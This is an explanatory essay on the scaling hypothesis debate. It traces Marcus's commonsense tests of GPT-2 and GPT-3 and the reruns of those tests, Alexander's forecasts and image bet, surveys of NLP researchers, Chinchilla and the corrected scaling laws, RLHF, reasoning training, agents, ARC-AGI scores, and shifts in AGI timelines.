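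In the summer of 2020, Gwern and at least one other person put the GPT-2 questions to GPT-3, and both reported that it handled them well. Marcus wanted to run his own tests with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, but OpenAI did not give them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had it, ran their questions. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), published that August, presented six new failures, each on a different kind of problem. In the best known, somebody with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

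They wrote that a hundred times more input data had helped, "but only a bit". By the figures in their articles, the text had grown about elevenfold, from 40 gigabytes to 450, while the number of parameters had grown a hundredfold.

Marcus and Davis expected enthusiasts to answer that a better prompt would work, and they found one that did. When they turned the grape juice story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly called the drink safe. But they were asking whether anyone could rely on the model, and they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will succeed. Gwern, who blamed such failures on bad prompts, was asking what the model could do at its best.

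The article printed only failures, though it linked to a complete list of the tests, which was more favourable to GPT-3. In 157 tests, based on about 80 examples, Marcus and Davis had counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. A model that is right 45% of the time about everyday situations isn't trustworthy, but the article's subtitle made the much stronger claim that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

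### The reruns of June 2022

Almost two years later, Alexander's *My Bet* described what he called the AI hype cycle. In his account, someone releases an impressive model, and somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the objectors find slightly harder ones.

To show this, Alexander gave OpenAI's latest model nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and the six that GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar examples of his own, to check that OpenAI hadn't given the model the answers to Marcus's prompts.

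| Situation | Original answer | Answer in June 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five (GPT-2) | Three |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 (GPT-2) | Four |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | In a tower in England (GPT-2) | In my purse |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half (GPT-3) | Take the legs off the table |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" (GPT-3) | At the dry cleaner's |
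| Lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court (GPT-3) | Wears it, with an apology to the court |

By his count, the model got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strict the marking is, and four and a half of the six. He blamed some of the remaining errors on Marcus's wording. When he asked about the keys in a plain question, the model correctly answered that they were on the table in the bar.

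Alexander said that none of this proved Marcus wrong, but he was less careful when he claimed that each failure "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model". His own rerun, more than two years after Marcus's first article, still had two clear failures among the nine. Although Alexander credited size in the post's title, the newer model had also been trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI never said that it was larger than the original GPT-3.

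Davis also spotted a flaw in the method. Alexander had rerun only questions that the earlier models got wrong, so he could see improvement but not deterioration. Suppose a model has a random 50% chance of getting each such question right and never improves. Rerunning six of its failures will correct about three on average, and there is roughly a one in three chance of correcting four or more. Luck matters less with real questions, because they differ in difficulty, but six are too few to rule it out.

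In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 examples, including ones the 2020 model had answered correctly. By their strict marking, the newer model succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% two years before. It gave fewer bizarre answers, but it also failed some questions that the older model had got right. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, while the 2022 model answered five.

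This is a much better design than Alexander's, but it doesn't show that progress had stalled. With so few questions, the five-point difference has a standard error of about seven, so the true change could be anything from a decline of several points to a gain of nearly 20. Marcus and Davis also marked the answers themselves, and they were strict. They failed one answer for suggesting asking for a fork to eat soup, though they considered the rest of it fine.

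### What each side was willing to bet

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw "zero qualitative change". He still found no model of the world behind the answers, only larger collections of word sequences. He denied moving the goalposts, which he said were all in *Rebooting AI*, a book he and Davis had sent to press before they had heard of GPT-2.

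He then offered Alexander a bet. If OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same architecture with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. This was a written prediction, as Gwern had asked for, but it didn't specify how many failures would count as "lots". A model could improve enormously and still fail many questions that two experts had a day to choose.

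Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many problems. He thought the failures proved less than Marcus believed. GPT-3 had roughly 100 billion parameters, and an admittedly irresponsible estimate for the brain is 100 trillion, so GPT-3's mistakes were weak evidence about what a brain-sized network would do. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the example shows that someone can fail such questions without lacking whatever adults use to answer them.

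Alexander then made forecasts of his own:

| Forecast | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% |
| The first generally accepted AGI descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% |
| It also does without the symbolic systems that Marcus wants people to add | 66% |
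| It also needs no further paradigm shift, beyond extras such as sensors and longer context windows | 40% |

The last row is close to the strong scaling hypothesis, which Alexander thought more likely false than true. He disagreed with Marcus mainly about whether people would have to build symbolic reasoning in by hand and how much anyone could learn from a list of mistakes.

### GPT-4's answers

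After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the model had answered all 15 of Alexander's prompts correctly. The prompts were again limited to questions that earlier models had failed. Still, luck is very unlikely to explain the perfect score, since a model with an even chance on each prompt would get all 15 right about once in 33,000 attempts.

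By then the questions were famous, so GPT-4 might have seen them in training. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, had already raised the question of whether OpenAI was patching failures that critics published. A commenter on the GPT-4 rerun pointed out that training on Marcus's articles wouldn't obviously help, since they contain the wrong answers rather than better ones. Deliberately written corrections would help, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether there were any. Another reader tried a couple of variations on the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well.

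Marcus's criticism of GPT-4, as quoted in that thread, was that people still could not predict which problems it would solve. He and Davis had written almost the same thing about GPT-3's prompts in 2020. His standard for reliability was therefore unchanged, although he used different examples, including questions about which word or letter came third in a sentence.

In 2025 a reader of Alexander's blog retried one of the original GPT-2 questions, in which everyone in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives in Springfield. GPT-2 had added that Peter didn't know Susan was a ghost. The 2025 model concluded that Peter loves Susan and gave the proof in logical notation. By 2026 OpenAI's models were producing important mathematics, and simple questions such as counting trophies were no longer a useful test of a leading model.

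### The bet on pictures

In June 2022, Alexander made a bet with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the things in a prompt but muddled the relations between them. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most such problems. Vitor thought they reflected something fundamental that these systems lacked, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building AGI.

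They agreed on five prompts, including a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, an image model got at least three of the five right in every detail, given ten attempts at each. Gwern would judge any dispute.

Three months later, Alexander claimed victory with Google's Imagen in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Because Imagen would not generate people, he had replaced all the humans in the prompts with robots, and he accepted a robot that didn't look much like a farmer. Readers objected. Professional evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only one of the five pictures, and Alexander withdrew the claim.

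| Date | Model | Alexander's count | Evaluators' count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | – |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | – | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | – |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | – |

Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got every picture right at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, after deciding that an orange-looking basketball counted as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

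Vitor was wrong by terms that both had accepted in advance, but progress was slower than the enthusiasts had expected. Alexander had half-jokingly predicted that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different", that would solve all of these problems. DALL-E 3 came out on time and managed two of the five. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 85 people had considered the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), and the community put the chance at 90%, but no model did.

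The bet doesn't show that size was responsible either, since GPT-4o produces images by a different method from DALL-E 2. After the January 2024 test, Surge AI wondered how well five short prompts measured image understanding. In 2025 Alexander wrote a harder prompt, with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key, and GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. He attributed this to something like a limit on working memory, and thought overcoming it might take new skills such as planning. He left open whether people would have to add those skills by hand.

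### Three meanings of the accusation

People use "moving the goalposts" for at least three different things, and only one of them is clearly a fault.

Gwern accuses the experts of the 2010s of making predictions, seeing them fail and carrying on as if they had never made them. If he is right, they deserve the criticism. The charge fits Marcus less well. He had called GPT-2 a failed experiment and suggested different approaches but, as Alexander complained, he could not point to any specific kind of reasoning problem that larger models would never solve. He therefore had few predictions to drop, which is a different weakness.

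A sceptic may also replace a test that turned out to be too easy, as Marcus plainly has. In 2020 he asked questions that a child could answer. He later made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about the state of AI at the end of 2027, and its terms include Pulitzer-quality writing and Nobel-quality discoveries, which are far beyond what nearly all people can do.

A commenter on the GPT-4 rerun defended moving the goalposts. The commenter argued that because nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence, people can only keep looking for significant abilities that a model lacks, and that "it's not AGI yet" is a fair verdict as long as they find some. Alexander accepted a version of this argument in *My Bet*. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that will say hello again in the middle of an hour-long conversation and would still not be intelligent if somebody fixed that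 fault.

The defence works as long as the critic claims only that AGI hasn't arrived. But Marcus also used the failures as evidence that scaling was the wrong approach, so it has to count against him when later models pass the same tests. Another commenter suggested a fairer test, arguing that if some class of problems will always be hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark from it that they keep doing badly on year after year. Marcus's six kinds of reasoning could have been the basis for such a benchmark, with new questions each time and a passing score set in advance.

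Finally, a sceptic may deny that passing a test shows understanding at all. Marcus had said the same about prediction before GPT-3 existed. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would avoid all the blunders Marcus and Davis had found, but added that even if they did, this wouldn't show that they were approaching AGI. Since he said so in advance, he wouldn't be moving the goalposts by repeating it after a later model succeeded. Gwern answers that any successful explanation of intelligence must reduce it to "just" some mechanism, so it can't be an objection by itself that a model is just predicting words.

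Those who hold this view need to explain why failure on Marcus's questions is such strong evidence about understanding if success would be no evidence at all. One explanation is that understanding might be necessary for reliable success, even if a system can get some answers right without it. But this makes Marcus's rule the reverse of Gwern's. Gwern takes a success as proof that the ability is there and a failure as proof of very little, whereas Marcus takes a failure as showing that the system lacks a model of the world and thinks a success may be mere pattern-matching. Two people who follow these rules can both become more confident after seeing the same 80 answers, half of them right.

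### The enthusiasts' own record

Gwern couldn't have answered yes to his own first question, since GPT-3 had surprised him too and he knew of nobody who had predicted its specific abilities. Yet *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes the past decade as unsurprising and easily predicted "if you listened to the right people". These statements are consistent only because he picked out the right people afterwards. A reader in 2010 would have had to choose Moravec and Sutskever from among everyone making confident claims about AI, many of whom are now forgotten.

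He has since done better than most of the people he criticised. His May 2022 retrospective contains a long list of predictions for the next two years, and he later marked many of them, including a badly wrong one about cautious tech giants. It also links to someone else's evaluation. But few of the predictions have a number or a probability attached, and he marks some of them generously. He calls a forecast about neural networks taking over the analysis of tables "largely true", even if the specialists "continue to deny it". He has not marked his prediction that self-driving cars would make no major progress.

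One of Alexander's own forecasts had also failed. In 2020 he expected GPT-like models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, as Vitor reminded him when challenging him that year. The largest dense language model at the time, PaLM, had 540 billion. Alexander's premature claim about Imagen was also goalpost-moving in the ordinary sense, since he changed the prompts and then marked the results leniently. Other people could stop him because he did this in public, on terms he had published.

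### What researchers believed in 2022

All of this assumes that there was a body of expert opinion to argue with. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, in the same weeks as Gwern's retrospective and Alexander's exchange with Marcus. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

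Only 17% of the survey's respondents agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree. This was the survey's largest gap between actual and predicted agreement.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
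| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Tests that use only text can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |

The statement about scaling differs slightly from the strong hypothesis because it concerns language problems rather than general intelligence. That makes it easier to accept, but "practically any important problem" is still a demanding standard. Many who rejected it still thought scaling was making progress, since 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. About half thought some important problems would require structures designed by experts, which is close to Marcus's position.

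The survey's results come from 327 people, about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 73% of respondents worked in universities. Many had heard of the survey on Twitter. Researchers at the companies that trained the largest models may well have thought differently. Still, to raise the figure from 17% to 47%, the researchers who didn't answer would have to be very different from those who did.

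Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of scaling did not reflect what researchers believed. Their survey supports Gwern's claim, in his retrospective, that scaling was "still a minority paradigm" whose opponents wrongly felt outnumbered. It fits his other complaint less well, because if most of the field had quietly switched from scoffing at scaling to calling it obvious, far more than 17% should have agreed that nothing else is needed. Researchers could find it obvious that larger models score better and still reject that claim, and in 2022 most of them apparently did.

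The survey also shows that most of the field had ruled out a passed text-only test as proof of understanding before GPT-4 took any. Only 36% thought such tests could measure understanding even in principle. Some of the researchers' opinions were also dated forecasts of the kind Gwern had asked for. In 2022, 30% expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years, and 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would clearly draw on the past half-century of linguistics or cognitive science.

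## Whether scale alone produced the progress since 2020

In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers about "existing techniques", which were already changing. Since GPT-3, labs have trained much larger models, but they have also changed how they divide compute between parameters and text, trained models on people's judgements, rewarded them for correct reasoning and given them tools. Whether scale alone produced the progress depends on which of these changes count as scale.

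On a narrow reading, the strong hypothesis holds that training a larger transformer to predict more text is enough. On a broad reading, it holds that people only need to spend more compute on simple, general methods, which may include other kinds of training. Gwern's wording fits the broad reading better, because he mentions tasks as well as data. But GPT-3 was evidence for the narrow reading, and most arguments in 2020 were about what a bigger text predictor would do.

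### Chinchilla

The first problem for the narrow reading was how to divide training compute between model size and amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a tenfold increase in compute go toward a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

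*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's size to a telescope's aperture and the length of its training to the exposure time. Increasing either can bring out finer detail. DeepMind's measurements suggested that the labs had been building large models and training them too briefly.

DeepMind tested this against its own model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

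| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| TriviaQA, no examples | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four MMLU subjects, though these included college mathematics and formal logic. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimizer and slightly changed the vocabulary, and it had only two large runs to compare. Still, changes that small are unlikely to explain gains of this size.

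According to DeepMind's fitted formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute. The formula also predicts that even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would only about match Chinchilla. So anyone who took the scaling hypothesis to mean that labs should keep adding parameters was wrong. But the correction did not require a new kind of network or training task, and it is consistent with the claim that more compute is enough if it is used sensibly.

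Labs soon exceeded the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that DeepMind's ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to answer hundreds of millions of requests a day may prefer to spend more on training a small model that is cheap to run.

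Some critics regard the success of small models as evidence against scaling. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* presents this case from the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who points out that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, a model with 22 times as many parameters. Falcon took only about five times as much compute, because its developers trained it on far fewer tokens per parameter. Llama still performed better with less compute, so better data and methods must have mattered too. Hooker's examples are strong evidence against measuring scale by parameter count, but they are weaker evidence against scaling compute.

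### The error in the 2020 law

In July 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on training language models at OpenAI, published a blog post called *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. Almeida wrote that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug, admitted missing it at the time, and asked for a corrective note on the paper.

The alleged bug concerns the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. Engineers usually raise it during a warm-up at the start of a run and then lower it gradually, which brings the loss down further. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. If they measured a model's loss after 5 billion tokens, the learning rate was still near its peak, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann and colleagues had already suspected in 2022 that this was why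 the two laws differed.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues had tested that explanation two years before Almeida's post, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time, in over 900 training runs. The exponent below measures how fast the best model size grows with compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that parameters and data grow at the same rate.

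| Correction, added in turn | Exponent |
| --- | --- |
| None (Kaplan's set-up) | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and other settings, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for most of the computation in small models, so leaving it out greatly understated how much computation they used. The long warm-up also made small models use more text than they needed. Lowering the learning rate to suit each run, the correction Almeida's account centres on, hardly changed the exponent, which reaches 0.50 in the final row without it.

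Almeida was therefore right that the law was wrong, but probably misidentified the main cause of the error. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* had also attributed the error mainly to a different cause.

The story gained new claims as it spread. The headline of a Chinese article, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, announces OpenAI's disgrace and a trillion-scale waste of compute. The article accuses the company of fooling its peers in three steps, and presents as a finding that French models learn grammar 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) traced that finding to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

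The more useful lesson for the scaling debate is how much depended on routine settings. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the laws as fundamentally about how to divide scarce compute between model size and data. The 2020 paper got that division wrong, and researchers at the best-funded labs followed its recommendation for two years. Its broader finding, that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, held up.

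### Training on human feedback

Chinchilla was still a plain text predictor. In the same month, OpenAI published a paper on InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People ranked the models' answers, a second network learned to predict the rankings, and OpenAI then trained the models to produce answers that this network scored highly.

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT took about 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the amount used to train GPT-3.

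No plausible scaling curve predicts that large an improvement from 2% more compute. But people were judging how useful the answers were, and a model can become more useful without gaining any knowledge. nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3 often failed because it had to infer what kind of text it was continuing. Feedback trained the model to respond with a helpful answer. This result supports Gwern's view that GPT-3 had knowledge that its answers didn't show, but it undermines the idea that a larger predictor would become a good assistant by itself.

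### Reasoning training and longer thinking

Reinforcement learning for reasoning is harder to reconcile with the narrow reading, because it improved results on problems with definite answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes the clearest example. The lab trained a base model on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. It rewarded correct answers in the right format and gave the model no examples of human reasoning to imitate.

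Further training after pretraining raised the model's score on the AIME, a contest for strong American school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers grew much longer during this training as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. DeepSeek later disclosed that the training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, around 4% of the time spent on pretraining.

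Gwern had expected something like this. In the May 2022 retrospective, Gwern wrote that "inner-monologue techniques" were producing striking gains, and suggested having a model invent hard problems and train on the answers it gave most often. So at least one leading advocate didn't regard such training as a departure from scaling. Reinforcement learning is also decades old, and DeepSeek's rewards were very simple.

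But nobody had derived this from the 2020 curves. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published new curves that showed test scores rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking. OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* objects to this sort of substitution because scaling laws were supposed to predict performance from data, parameters and compute. That is a fair complaint about the word "law", since the new curves covered a much shorter range than the 2020 trend and measured something other than loss.

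### Tools and agents

An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this can help, using real bug reports from open-source software. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 1.3% of the bugs when it received files that looked relevant and had to write the fix in one go. The same model fixed 12.5% when it could search the code, edit files and run tests through commands designed for it.

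Nobody had enlarged the network or trained it further, although the agent did use more compute per bug. The design of the commands also mattered. On a smaller set of the same problems, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with the special interface. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* says this kind of hand-built help will eventually be outperformed, and newer models do need less of it.

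### How the wording decides the answer

| Change | Extra training compute | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla's balance | None | Allowed, if "larger" includes more text | Allowed |
| Human feedback | Under 2% | Not allowed | Allowed, though it needs human labels |
| Reasoning training | About 4% at DeepSeek | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Longer thinking | None, but more for each answer | Not allowed | Allowed |
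| Tools and agents | None | Not allowed | Doubtful, since people design them |

The narrow reading of the scaling hypothesis is false as an account of the past six years. The broad reading holds up better, but it has become hard to disprove, because any successful use of compute can be counted as scaling. A fairer test is whether progress has needed a basically different kind of network, and as far as anyone outside the labs knows, it hasn't.

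The weak hypothesis also passes or nearly passes that test, since human feedback and reasoning training look a lot like two of the pieces researchers would need if it were true. They were much simpler than the brain modules Gwern thought DeepMind had in mind, and they built on a general text predictor instead of working alongside it.

Ivanov estimates that about half of open models' recent improvement would have happened without better text prediction. This is the nearest thing to a measured split, but the two halves may not be separable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods bring little or no benefit in small training runs and more in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method saves 10% of the compute in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. That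 larger gain depends on both the method and the scale, so it can't be meaningfully divided between them.

### ARC as a worked case

In 2020 Gwern asked sceptics to name a specific task and a number that would change their minds. ARC is a good candidate for the task. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019 as a test of learning new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so wide reading helps less than on most tests.

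ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the test, has published two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses more complicated rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the goal.

| Date | Model | Version | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 1 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times more computation |
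| May 2025 | o3 | 2 | 3% |
| March 2026 | Leading models | 3 | Under 1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 | 95.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 79% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 | 70.3%, or 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models |

The scores up to December 2024 come from ARC Prize's announcement of the o3 result. The first scores on the newer versions come from ARC Prize's papers *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Mowshowitz reported the November 2026 scores.

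For four years, pretraining on far more compute hardly raised scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Then o3, a reasoning model, jumped to roughly human level within months. Announcing the result, Chollet wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

That claim was a little too strong. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had scored about 50% on public ARC puzzles with GPT-4o. He had the model write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This took a lot of computation and some clever prompting, but no new training. GPT-4o could evidently generate many of the right rules but not identify them, much like nostalgebraist's picture of a babbler without a critic.

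The ARC results are therefore strong evidence against the narrow reading, at least at the sizes people have tried, but they fit the broad one better. Once reasoning training existed, models went from 3% to 95.8% on the second version in 18 months. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that gain came from larger base models, more reinforcement learning or practice on similar puzzles. OpenAI had already trained the o3 preview on most of the public training puzzles. Astra's two scores on the third version differ by 30 points, which shows that the set-up around a model can still matter a lot.

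### Gwern's forecasts of May 2022

Gwern's retrospective contains predictions for the following two years, when reasoning models had not yet appeared. The middle column gives Gwern's later notes. The verdicts apply to mid-2024 unless they mention another date.

| Forecast | Gwern's later note | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs costing $10 million become ordinary | None | Right |
| Written-out reasoning and self-training bring more gains | Still no end in sight | Right |
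| Video is the next medium to fall | None | Right |
| Somebody gets round to generating music | Suno and Udio did | Right |
| PaLM stays the largest dense model | None | Right, among models of known size |
| Sparse models become really useful | Yes, in a different form | Right |
| Neural networks take over the analysis of tables | "Largely true" | Disputed |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's many-task model, handles robots, code and chat | Unknown; DeepMind dropped the research | Untested |
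| Chinese AI is probably overrated | None | Defensible then, much less so now |
| The largest vision models resist adversarial examples | Not yet proven | Wrong |
| Continual learning comes naturally | Supported by research but not in use | Wrong |
| Tech giants keep their models from the public | The most important wrong prediction | Wrong |
| Self-driving cars make no major progress | None | Arguable then, wrong now |

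Six of the thirteen predictions were right, which is good for such a specific list, although a few were fairly safe. Most of those six were about people applying more compute to something they were already doing. Two of the clearly wrong predictions were about benefits that Gwern expected scale to bring without special effort, and these bear more directly on whether scale alone produced the progress.

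The forecast about self-driving cars failed. Gwern thought that established companies like Waymo were too cautious to deploy anything new and that a brash start-up might have to do it, but *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

Gwern also suggested that "perhaps" mathematics would be the next surprise, because automated theorem proving seemed close to a sudden change. The suggestion was too tentative to score as a prediction, but it looks very good now.

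### A return to research, or more scaling

Ilya Sutskever, whose belief in scaling Gwern had treated as OpenAI's secret, has since changed his emphasis. In a December 2024 talk, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but there was only one internet to train on. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do, and thought that models generalised dramatically worse than people.

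By then Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded a company with far less compute than the largest labs, so he had reasons to hope that ideas would matter more. But he also knew better than almost anyone what scaling had achieved. Continual learning and robustness were the two blessings on Gwern's list that had not arrived, and their absence fits Sutskever's complaint about generalisation.

Many researchers agreed with him. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question has the same weakness as the 2022 question, because "current approaches" could mean only text prediction or also include the reasoning models of the previous six months. *AI scaling myths* goes further than "unlikely"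 and gives virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI. It argues that developers are running out of good text and that the market favors smaller models.

Later results make it hard to maintain that the approach of early 2025 was close to exhausted. OpenAI's loss record shows pretraining improving faster in 2026 than before, and ARC-AGI-2 went from nearly impossible to nearly solved after the AAAI report came out. Neither result shows that scale alone was responsible, and OpenAI's own researchers credit some of the gains to better methods.

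People also disagree about what would show that scaling is exhausted. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, on Gwern's website, argues that the phrase should mean returns worse than the known power laws predict. Those laws always implied shrinking gains, so a disappointing new model doesn't by itself show that the trend has broken. This is right about loss, but customers and investors pay for abilities, and no such law ever predicted how those would improve.

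*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* makes a more testable case for scaling. It estimates that companies can still train models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best ones now deployed, probably between 2029 and 2031. That increase would be slightly larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The author expects spending on training to level off after that unless AGI has arrived, and concedes that even this much compute is "plausibly not enough".

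## What the argument changed among people working on AI safety

People who worried about AI in 2020 had to plan before they knew whether scale would be enough. If there was a modest chance that a direct successor of GPT-3 would be the powerful AI they had in mind, they had less time to prepare than they had thought, and a much better idea of what to prepare for. Several wrote within weeks that they had changed their timelines (their estimates of when AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive). Examples of people changing careers or research topics are harder to find.

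### Timelines

*My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) gives the clearest before-and-after figures. Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, forecast in 2015 when AGI would arrive and revised that forecast in August 2020. He defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (at least 95%) economically valuable work.

| Chance of AGI | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 |
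| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan chose the exact years by gut feeling, but he had reasons for shortening his timelines. He had expected a shortage of labelled data to hold the field back. According to the two scaling studies he compared, a network ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data. He had assumed that people would have to label it, but GPT-3 learned from unlabelled text. He had also once guessed that progress towards AGI would come equally from compute and better algorithms, but now attributed 65% to compute and 35% to algorithms. A larger role for compute shortens timelines because worldwide demand for hardware is a stronger force than the growth of the research community.

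GPT-3 prompted Irpan to write the post, but he had already changed his estimates before people started trying the model, and he didn't think GPT-3 alone justified a radical change. So the samples that impressed many people that summer can't have been the main reason he changed his estimates, though the paper may have contributed.

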